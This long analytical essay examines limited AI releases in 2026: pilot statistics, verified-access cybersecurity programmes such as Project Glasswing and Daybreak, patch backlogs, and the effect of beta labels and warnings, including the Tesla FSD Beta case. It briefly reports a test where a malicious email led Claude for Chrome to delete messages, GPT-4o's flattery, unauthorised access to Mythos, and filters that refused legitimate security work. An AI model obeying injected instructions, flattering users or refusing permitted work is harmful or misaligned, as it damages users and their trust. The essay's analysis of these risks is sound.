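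The testers suffer less harm than the same number of ordinary people would. But the more carefully a company picks safe users, the less it can learn about everybody else from a pilot with few reported problems, so the second premise works against the third. Adding more testers of the same kind would not help, just as it would not have helped OpenAI catch GPT-4o's flattery.

The pilot could also overstate the public rate, by almost twofold if 20 per cent of testers were vulnerable. Given the figures on depression among daily users, this is a real possibility for a companion app or a general chatbot, but less likely for a coding tool.

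A company that knows who is vulnerable can estimate the rate for each group separately and then weight the results by each group's share of the public. But it is hard to find enough cases. The pilot above includes just 100 vulnerable testers, who would produce one case every ten months on average. By the earlier rule of 3 ÷ p, the company would need about 3,000 vulnerable testers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a case within a month. If the harm is serious, the company would do better to have clinicians play users in crisis, much as Anthropic hired people to play criminals.

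### What enthusiasts do with a faulty product

Skilled enthusiasts may notice faults sooner and recover from them better. One developer in *What Needs Attention?* checked everything the AI produced before it went into a finished product, which reduces the chance that a mistake does damage. Another used AI for side projects and small scripts but not for code "that I can put my name behind", which makes any damage less severe.

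Enthusiasts may also demand more of a product. A third developer described spending a lot of time on the AI's suggestions, trusting that they were good, before finding that they did not work for the business. Because enthusiasts use a product more, they can suffer more harm overall despite their skill. If an enthusiast is half as likely as an ordinary user to come to harm on each use, but uses the product five times as often, the enthusiast suffers two and a half times as much harm on average.

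Early users may also be more forgiving, since someone who has waited months or paid $200 has a reason to want the product to be good. CBS News reports that people who pay for AI seem satisfied and tend to keep their subscriptions, which could mean that the products are good or that people who would have been dissatisfied never signed up. Even a skilled user can work around a fault without reporting it, so the company may not learn of it.

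Whether early users' skill lowers the risk more than their enthusiasm raises it probably depends on the product. Skill should help most with coding tools, where a developer can run the program and see whether it works. It should help less with agents that act on a user's email or bank account, because the damage may be done before anyone can check, and an enthusiast is likely to connect more accounts. The type of user also still matters a great deal for agents because few people have tried them. In March 2026, only 9 per cent of people who had used AI in the past week told Ipsos that they had ever let it complete tasks on its own.

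### Bystanders

Even careful first users can affect people the company did not select. The women whom users digitally undressed with Grok had no say in who got the tool, and neither did the pedestrians who shared a road with Tesla's test drivers. Skill makes a user who means harm more dangerous, since a practised user is better at getting past a filter.

Careful users protect other people from accidents to some extent, by catching mistakes before they spread. But being able to recover from a mistake mainly helps the user. If a user's agent forwards a friend's private email to the wrong person, the user can change their own passwords and settings, but the friend can't make the email private again.

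Harm to bystanders can also reach the vulnerable people whom the company kept out of the test. In the calculation above, only 1 per cent of testers were vulnerable. If the harm falls instead on strangers whom the testers affect, about 10 per cent of those strangers are vulnerable, as in the rest of the public, and the rate is 10.9 in 100,000 again. The company may still not hear about the harm, because a bystander often doesn't know which product was involved and can't use a feedback button inside the app without an account.

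A limited launch can still protect bystanders by reducing the number of users who might harm them, but it protects them less when each user can reach many people. For example, one careless tester's agent could send a false message to all 500 people in the tester's address book.

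## Access limited to verified users

With verified access, unlike a waitlist or a paywall, a company asks what a person wants the product for and can set conditions that apply after it grants access. In 2026, AI companies used it mainly for models that are good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker break into software. The user's identity matters a great deal for these models because a company checking its own code and a criminal looking for a way in need much the same help.

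A full verified-access scheme includes published criteria, a check of identity and purpose, security conditions, monitoring and a way to withdraw access. An ordinary waitlist usually has only a way to withdraw access, since a company can close any account.

### Claude Mythos, April to November

In early April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. The partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, were to find and fix flaws in important software before anyone else had a model as capable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that outsiders reached the model through a contractor's access. A security executive quoted in the article thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access too. As with GPT-3's developers, the number of organisations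 admitted is a poor guide to how many people could use the model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group included power, water and healthcare companies, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also gained access. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before joining.

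In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that no developer it knew of had built. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that passed some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Glasswing members the less restricted version, Mythos 5. The public release is compatible with the earlier statement because Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and with Fable 5 it gave up some precision. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, told Axios that Fable 5 was deliberately conservative and might turn away legitimate security work.

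Both models were offline within days. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, and it disabled the models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Disabling them for everyone suggests that Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The law firm advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

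In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, to return for a small group of trusted defenders while Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government apparently had more confidence in knowing who the users were than in a filter. Many security experts disagreed with the shutdown. One of them, Alex Stamos of Stanford, said he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't also have (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

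Anthropic later brought Fable back. On 6 October it opened three tiers of verified access to its strongest models, and in November it added Mythos 5.2.

### What each tier requires

The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team is a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
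|---|---|---|---|
| Work permitted | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of expertise, such as accreditation | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the middle tier blocks |
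| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Stronger login, company-controlled devices, network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

To qualify for the middle tier, a small testing firm without an accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the top tier.

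Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. By default it keeps customers' data to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

Anthropic does not verify all of these conditions. Its software can enforce a rule about access keys, but organisations attest to their own background checks and network controls, so those conditions depend partly on the applicant's honesty. The lowest tier is also fairly easy to apply for. An independent researcher needs a paid plan, a description of their work, a passport or similar document, and perhaps a live selfie. Approved researchers get access to Mythos models with safeguards set for defensive work. Six months earlier, Anthropic was choosing its partners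 a few dozen at a time.

### One model with different safeguards

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Cyber Verification Program adjusts those safeguards by tier. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable, the public version, scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos, the restricted one, scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

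Requiring verification only for certain uses limits access much more narrowly than a waitlist or a paywall. DALL·E 2's waitlist and Grok's paywall kept people from harmless pictures as well as harmful ones. Unverified users can still use Fable 5.2 for nearly everything else, so Anthropic can keep the limit for longer without denying the public the whole product.

Companies can also share a model's benefits without letting people direct it. Since August, Anthropic has used Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't use it to give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because they can try to steer the model towards harm. Customers who receive only a patch have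 far less scope to do this.

OpenAI changes the model as well as the safeguards around it. Its Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for simulated attacks. Blue removes the outer filters from the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of attacks:

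- GPT-5.6 Sol with normal safeguards: 1.5 per cent
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue: 2.0 per cent
- GPT-5.6-Cyber through Red: 95.0 per cent

The first two figures are close because Sol's training makes it refuse such requests even without the filters. The test left out the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, so the small difference doesn't mean Blue is useless. But the results do show how much depends on the Red check, since a person who passes it dishonestly goes from almost no help with these requests to almost complete help.

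### OpenAI's wider door

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was then admitting only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI wanted clear criteria and automated identity checks. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

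Fewer users could access the most capable versions. An OpenAI help page warned that buying a contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, whereas a paywall admits anyone who pays. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, the company offered GPT-6 Cyber first to selected Red customers in November and to the rest over the following weeks, so some customers who had already passed the check had to wait.

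On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations at the government's request. President Trump had signed an order that month setting up voluntary reviews of advanced models, lasting up to 30 days before public release. OpenAI said it had shared the participants' names with the government, but it did not name them publicly. Constantin reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026) that officials had approved each participant.

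OpenAI complied but objected, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. The company called the preview a short-term step towards wider release. According to Quartz (2026), Sol reached the general public on 9 July, after 13 days, once the administration had approved it.

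The preview was supposed to show whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still do their work. The twenty trusted organisations could help show whether honest users were obstructed, because they would soon notice a filter that often blocked ordinary work. They were poorly suited to testing for misuse, since they had presumably been chosen because they were unlikely to misuse anything. OpenAI relied instead on hired experts and on automated attacks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. In its announcement, OpenAI named no result that would have delayed the public release, so in this respect the preview resembled an ordinary waitlist.

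### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic says Glasswing gave defenders a "window of time". The number of flaws they fixed is a better measure of whether they used it than the number they found.

In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The best evidence that flaws were fixed comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox users who install the update benefit from those fixes.

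The record is weaker for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security site, reproduced Anthropic's May count of flaws, which Anthropic updated in November. The figures cover flaws of every severity that Mythos and other Claude models found.

| Date | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | Remaining |
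|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled, even though the share patched doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

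The table probably makes the maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic's count misses some patches, some reports were too recent for a fix, and 3,225 of the November reports were sent without outside review and may include false alarms. However, a patch protects only the people who install it.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, called the low number of patches in the spring "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic argues that publishing a flaw before users have a fix would help attackers. It now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check the details against it. This partly answers the objection, but outsiders still can't examine most of the findings.

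Anthropic also blamed a shortage of people to check reports and write fixes, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. This suggests that staff and control over the code mattered more than access to the restricted model, though the comparison is rough because those flaws may have been easier.

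The window may also have been shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Sol was available to the public by 9 July, about three months after Glasswing began. It had safeguards, so the public did not get the equivalent of an unrestricted Mythos, but criminals no longer had to get past a list of partners and needed only to beat a filter.

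Each stronger model also opens a new window of this kind. In November, OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had thoroughly repaired in the spring. Some of the flaws may have been in newer code, but a few months of early access still don't rid a program of every serious flaw.

My reading of these numbers would be different if somebody had counted the attacks that the delay prevented, which nobody has.

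### Who gets to defend themselves

Axios described AI companies as "kingmakers" in cybersecurity. A security firm with access to Mythos could find flaws that its competitors missed, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Deciding who gets the product is also good business, even for a company that sincerely fears misuse. Shao reported that spending on AI security was heading for $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before, and OpenAI had just hired a chief revenue officer from that industry.

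Published criteria help because they at least show a rejected firm what it lacks. An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the grounds for refusal, which included the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable but leave Anthropic plenty of discretion, and a rejected applicant's remedy is to reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

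Exclusion harms security as well as fairness. A small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may need help more than Microsoft does. Defenders outside the programmes also face the public models' filters, and many reported high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Both companies accept much of this. OpenAI wrote in June that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* later promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other help. Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and opened its lowest tier to individuals. These measures do more to lower the price of access than to limit the companies' power over it, because credits for a company's own models make defenders more dependent on that company, and the company still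 decides who qualifies.

Government approval shifts the decision about who gets access from the company to the state, but doesn't make it more transparent. The roughly 20 organisations that got Sol first were not named, and the June order against Anthropic divided users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone defends networks or attacks them.

### Could it work for consumer products?

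Security testers can show evidence of their work, such as a certificate, a credit for a past discovery or written permission from a system's owner. Biology research is similar enough that Anthropic runs a separate verification programme for it. But someone who wants to edit a photograph of a woman has no equivalent document, and a person planning to humiliate her can give the same reason for the edit as a friend would.

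The rarer abusers are among applicants, the more honest people a check refuses for each abuser it stops. Suppose a check stops 90 per cent of abusers and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of honest applicants (all figures here are invented). If a security programme has 10,000 applicants and 1 in 100 is an abuser, the check stops 90 abusers and refuses 198 honest people, or about two for each abuser stopped. If a consumer app has 10 million applicants and 1 in 10,000 is an abuser, it stops 900 abusers and refuses 199,980 honest people, or about 222 for each abuser stopped. A check of purpose would probably also catch fewer than 90 per cent of the app's abusers, because there is so little to check.

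Many consumer harms involve no bad purpose. An identity check can confirm that a chatbot's user is an adult, but it can't rule out that the user is depressed or will be in six months.

A company can check whether a user has permission more easily than it can check the user's purpose. An image tool could require a live selfie that matches the face in the uploaded photo before it edits a real person. This would block most of what users did to photos of strangers with Grok, and it would test some users' claims that they were the person in the picture. It would also block harmless edits of family photos unless the relatives took part. Similarly, a finance tool can require proof that the user controls an account before it reads the balance, though this doesn't make its advice correct.

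Companies could also copy the practice of supplying only finished results. A photo app that removes backgrounds and accepts no written instructions gives people far fewer ways to misuse it than a chatbot does.

Monitoring is harder to transfer to consumer chatbots. Mythos customers accept that Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default, and most of them are organisations doing paid work. Consumers tell chatbots about their marriages, debts and illnesses. Linking those conversations to a passport and keeping them for inspection would create a new risk for every honest user in order to monitor a small number of dishonest ones.

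## How beta labels and warnings affect users' caution

A release label avoids most of the problems of verified access. It turns nobody away and requires no passport, and a company can add one to a consumer app in an afternoon. But a label reduces harm only if it makes users behave differently, and the fourth premise is that it does. For that to happen, users have to notice the label, understand what could go wrong and what to do about it, believe the warning applies to them, and act on it at the moment of risk, which may come months after they first saw it.

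The share of users a label affects shrinks at each step between noticing it and acting on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of users notice a label, half of those understand it, 80 per cent of those believe it, and half of those act on it when it matters. Then 16 per cent of users take more care. If taking care halves a person's chance of harm, total harm falls by 8 per cent. Making the label large enough for everybody to notice would raise that reduction to 10 per cent, while making it clear enough for everybody who notices it to understand would raise it to 16 per cent.

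A "beta" label doesn't identify a hazard or a precaution. Someone connecting a bank account to a finance "preview" can't tell from the word whether the balances might be out of date, the advice might be wrong or the connection might be insecure. It would be sensible to check the bank's own app in the first case, ask an adviser in the second and not connect the account in the third. At Descript, "beta" can mean that a feature works well but isn't yet available on every platform, and a user who assumes that meaning has no reason to be careful.

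### What experiments have tested

No published experiment seems to compare how people use the same AI product with and without a "beta", "experimental" or "preview" label. One of the closest studies is *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), but both of those labels are praise, so it can't show how people respond to a cautionary one. The rest of the evidence is also indirect, and much of it concerns warnings more explicit than "beta".

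The best experiment is about flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for example over excluding someone. Each discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable. A control group saw no label. The other three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

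- **Basic:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery:** the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Flattery and harm:** the same warning, plus a sentence saying that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The table gives each effect as *d*, the difference from the control group's average divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

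| Outcome | Basic | Flattery | Flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way* | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | Under 0.08 either way* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way* | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| User's belief that they were in the right | −0.05* | −0.08* | −0.09* |
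| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03* | +0.06* | −0.01* |

These effects are small. Even at −0.18, if one person who saw the warning and one who didn't were picked at random, the person who saw it would trust the chatbot less only about 55 per cent of the time. The flattery warning named the hazard and stayed on the screen while the chatbot was flattering people, which is far more than a "beta" label does, but it made little difference to what people thought of their own behaviour or planned to do next.

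It is safer to conclude that the warnings made little difference than that they made none. For users' belief that they were in the right, the data are compatible with reductions of up to 0.19 for the flattery warning and 0.20 for the longer one. Both exceed 0.15, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect worth caring about. The estimates of −0.08 and −0.09 are also close to the −0.11 that counted as a real fall in trust. The evidence on repairing the conflict is firmer, at least for the longest warning, where the data rule out an improvement of more than 0.09.

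Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results. The warnings did not change how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared about them, and flattery may work through that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them, which would be a failure at the third step. I would add that none of the banners named a precaution, such as asking a friend for the other side of the story.

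Flattery may also be an unusually hard case for warnings. A user who reads "may make mistakes" can look up a date or a price, but not whether they were unkind to their sister. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about factual errors fail in the same way.

### Disclaimers in different places

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study published in August, tested whether a more prominent disclaimer helps at the first step. Fifty-two people each read about ten short paragraphs on finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. The disclaimer on AI paragraphs warned that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". After each paragraph, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted it and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

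Participants' average rating of the disclaimer's influence was 3.23 for the small version, 3.40 for the bold one and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question evidently measured something other than influence, perhaps a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether placement matters. The sample was also small and highly educated, and nobody had to act on what they read.

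In written answers to Todkar's study, some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar doesn't show how common this reaction is. If it is common, a company could add a warning in good faith and end up with more trusting users.

### The attraction of "new"

A release label might also attract people. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which version got which label, so a nicer colour could not explain the result.

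Up to 77 per cent of participants (about 37 of 48) preferred the version labelled "new", compared with the 24 people expected by chance. The "new" search engine also got ratings up to 7.1 per cent higher. People who were comfortable with technology also showed this bias.

"Beta" suggests that a product is unfinished as well as new, so the preference for new products may weaken or even reverse. But companies use betas to attract keen early customers, as in Mehra and Shrimali's model. If a label made 20 per cent more people try a product while reducing the chance of harm per use by 8 per cent, total harm would rise by about 10 per cent (1.20 × 0.92 = 1.10).

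Ma and colleagues also found some evidence that one word can change behaviour. People missed 9.7 per cent fewer targets with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2 per cent fewer errors with the "new" keyboard. These were simple laboratory tasks, very different from checking a chatbot's tax advice, but the results are a reason not to assume that a short label can affect only opinions.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta

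The best-known beta label on a dangerous product was Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, launched in October 2020. It extended Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system designed for highways, to city streets, where it could steer, turn and change lanes. Despite the name, the driver had to supervise it constantly.

The first users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta included presidents of Tesla owners' clubs, YouTubers and influencers. In September 2021, Tesla opened applications to other American owners who had bought the Full Self-Driving package, which then cost $10,000, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Rolls Out "FSD Beta Button" & "Safety Score"* (2021). Applicants also needed a high driving score. InsideEVs reported that Tesla would first admit owners with a perfect 100, then those with 99, 98 and so on.

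Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* explains that the score, itself a beta, combined five measures of driving behaviour over up to 30 days to estimate the likelihood of a future collision. This was a better way to choose safe users than a price or a queue, because it measured something related to the harm. However, it measured how people drove, whereas using FSD Beta safely required watching a machine drive and taking over in time. Owners also knew that Tesla was scoring them, so an impatient driver could drive carefully for a month and then return to old habits.

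Tesla later dropped its requirements that drivers score at least 80 and drive 100 miles on Autopilot, according to a software tracker's report cited by Teslarati. One owner who got the software had a score of 62 and regularly drove on a racetrack. Tesla kept the "Beta" label, but the drivers it was meant to caution now included some whom Tesla would previously have refused.

Tesla supplemented the beta label with an email warning new users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The email told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, especially around blind corners, at intersections and in narrow spaces. This is a good warning by the standard of the four steps, since it names the hazard, the precaution and the places where drivers would need it.

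### Interviews with the drivers

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. All of them had Autopilot, and 82 per cent also had FSD Beta. The table shows how many drivers mentioned each kind of behaviour or feeling. A dash means the researchers recorded no such theme for that system.

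| What drivers described | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Driving with one hand | 63 | 31 |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Driving without hands on the wheel | 21 | 2 |
| Letting their mind wander, or falling asleep | 15 | – |
| A heavier workload | – | 25 |
| More stress | – | 19 |

Drivers said they were much more careful with FSD Beta than with Autopilot. One had gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Others using FSD Beta gripped the wheel, held a foot over the pedals and compared themselves to babysitters. At first sight, this is what the fourth premise predicts.

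But the software's frequent mistakes gave drivers a more obvious reason to be careful than the label did. One driver took control 43 times on an 11-mile round trip, and said the car had changed lanes on its own. FSD Beta also drove on city streets, which have more obstacles, while drivers used Autopilot largely on highways. The interviews can't separate the effects of the label, the email, the roads and the mistakes. To do that, Tesla would have had to give similar drivers the same software under different labels.

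Interviews also rely on people's own accounts of what they do, and drivers may hide bad habits or give the answer they think is right. One driver explained staying alert by saying that the car would do "the wrong thing at the wrong time", which is almost Tesla's own wording. That driver may have taken the warning seriously or only remembered it. The counts cover only what people mentioned, so the 57 who didn't mention taking their eyes off the road with Autopilot may still have done so.

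The sample was also unusual, as it was 91 per cent male and made up of FSD Beta users recruited through online Tesla communities. This kind of research can easily miss people who had a fright and gave up. A later study of 17 drivers, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), included only active users with at least six months' experience of FSD. None of these interviews can show whether the label changed the number of crashes.

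Being a beta tester also led some people to look for situations the car couldn't handle. Nine drivers told Nordhoff and colleagues that they changed their routes because of FSD Beta, often to test it. One looked for difficult situations by driving to destinations that an app picked at random from a couple of hundred local addresses. Another tested it at 6:30 on a Sunday morning, when nobody was around. Both helped Tesla find faults, but the first took more risk on other people's streets than an ordinary trip required.

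### When the product improves

Drivers may become less cautious when a system rarely makes mistakes. Nordhoff and colleagues attribute complacency among users of Tesla's Autopilot to its consistently good performance, which led people to trust it too much. The manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and the car checked for pressure on it. Some drivers defeated the check with a weight, in one case a stack of pennies. They understood the instruction but no longer believed they needed to follow it.

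An improved product can be safer overall even if its users become complacent. Suppose a car makes four mistakes a mile and an alert driver misses one in 1,000. That leaves 4 uncorrected mistakes per 1,000 miles. If the car improves to one mistake per 100 miles but a bored driver misses one in 20, that leaves 0.5 uncorrected mistakes per 1,000 miles. The driver is 50 times as likely to miss each mistake, but the number of uncorrected mistakes falls by seven-eighths. A permanent "beta" label explains little of that drop, because the label is the same before and after the improvement.

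Drivers' vigilance with FSD Beta is probably a poor guide to how people use chatbots. When a car swerves towards a truck, the fault is obvious, and the driver learns to be careful within minutes. A chatbot's wrong answer usually looks like a right one. Users can go for months without discovering a mistake and come to trust the chatbot as drivers came to trust Autopilot, even if it is much less reliable than Autopilot.

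### From "Beta" to "Supervised"

Tesla replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)" in the spring of 2024, almost a year after Elon Musk said that version 12 would end the beta, as Stumpf (2024) reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised*. The release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.3.10* (2024), still included the warning "Do not become complacent." The new label is an improvement because it at least hints at the driver's job, whereas "Beta" describes the state of the software.

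The rest of the name, "Full Self-Driving", still suggested that the car could drive itself. A product name is also a label, and people see it more often than any warning email. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 42 per cent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, according to Futurism. The survey didn't cover FSD and can't show that the name "Autopilot" was the cause. Still, one cautious word in brackets seems unlikely to outweigh the rest of the name.

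Germany's transport ministry objected to the name for this reason, calling it misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times. By October 2026 Tesla had renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*), but it kept the old name in the United States. The German web page still promised that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision. Tesla and Germany had also agreed to cap the system's speed at 10 per cent above the legal limit. Reuters had reported that the version approved in the Netherlands could go up to 50 per cent over. The cap is probably the more important change, because it works even if the driver ignores all the on-screen text.

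Nobody seems to have measured whether either renaming changed how people drive. The 2024 renaming would be a poor natural experiment because it came with a redesigned system for driving on city streets. Drivers who became more or less careful that spring could have been reacting to the new software rather than the new name.

Tesla has also fixed faults that it could otherwise only have warned drivers to watch for. In 2023 it recalled cars with FSD Beta and sent out an update to improve how they handled certain manoeuvres, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. The update helped drivers equally whether or not they had read the email.

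### Warnings at the moment of risk

A standing label says the same thing whether the product is right or wrong, but people can trust a product too little as well as too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tracked people's trust in an AI assistant and found that they over-relied on it most when they rated their trust at 9 or 10, and under-relied on it most when they rated it below 5. A label that made everyone slightly more suspicious would therefore help people with high trust, but could make people with low trust reject more good advice.

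A warning that appears only when an answer looks wrong could be harder to ignore than a permanent beta label. Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong. A permanent label appears on all 1,000, and because 95 per cent of them are correct, people learn to ignore it. Now suppose that software flags 40 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 48 of the right ones. About 45 per cent of the 88 warnings are justified, which is often enough to make checking worthwhile. But users may assume that the other 912 answers are correct, although 10 of them are wrong.

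There is some evidence that warnings of this kind work outside chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checkers' labels have reduced how much people believe and share false content. But those labels are attached to particular items and concern claims about the outside world, whereas a beta label applies to everything a product does.

Another option is to give people a measured error rate, so they have a basis for deciding how much to rely on the AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, some participants learned that an AI adviser had picked the right person in only one of five sets. An error rate is harder to supply for a general chatbot, which may be excellent at translation and poor at counting, so the company would need a figure for each kind of task.

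A required confirmation goes further because the product won't continue until the user responds. When a malicious email got Claude for Chrome to delete a user's messages in a test, a confirmation request before the deletion would have given the user a chance to stop it. But people can confirm without thinking, just as Tesla drivers could pass the steering-wheel check without watching the road. Several drivers told Nordhoff and colleagues that they kept a hand on the wheel mainly to satisfy the sensor.

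How often a product asks for approval probably has a large effect on users' caution. If an agent asks 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the user will approve harmless requests for an average of 50 days before the first dangerous one, and by then will be approving by reflex. If the agent asks only before it sends money or permanently deletes something, there are fewer requests and a larger share of them deserve attention, but the company has to decide correctly which actions are serious.

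A product can also penalize misuse. Nordhoff and colleagues point to "Autopilot Jail", drivers' name for temporarily losing access to Autopilot after misusing it. They argue that safe use may need to come from design, because people who understand a system's limits may still ignore them. This penalty depends on detecting misuse, and a weight on the steering wheel can fool a sensor that measures only pressure.

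### Labels and forgiveness

A company might argue that user caution is the wrong standard for judging a beta label. The label may be meant to make people expect faults, so that they aren't angry when they find some. This is a reasonable purpose, and it would make the label useful to the company whether or not users took more care.

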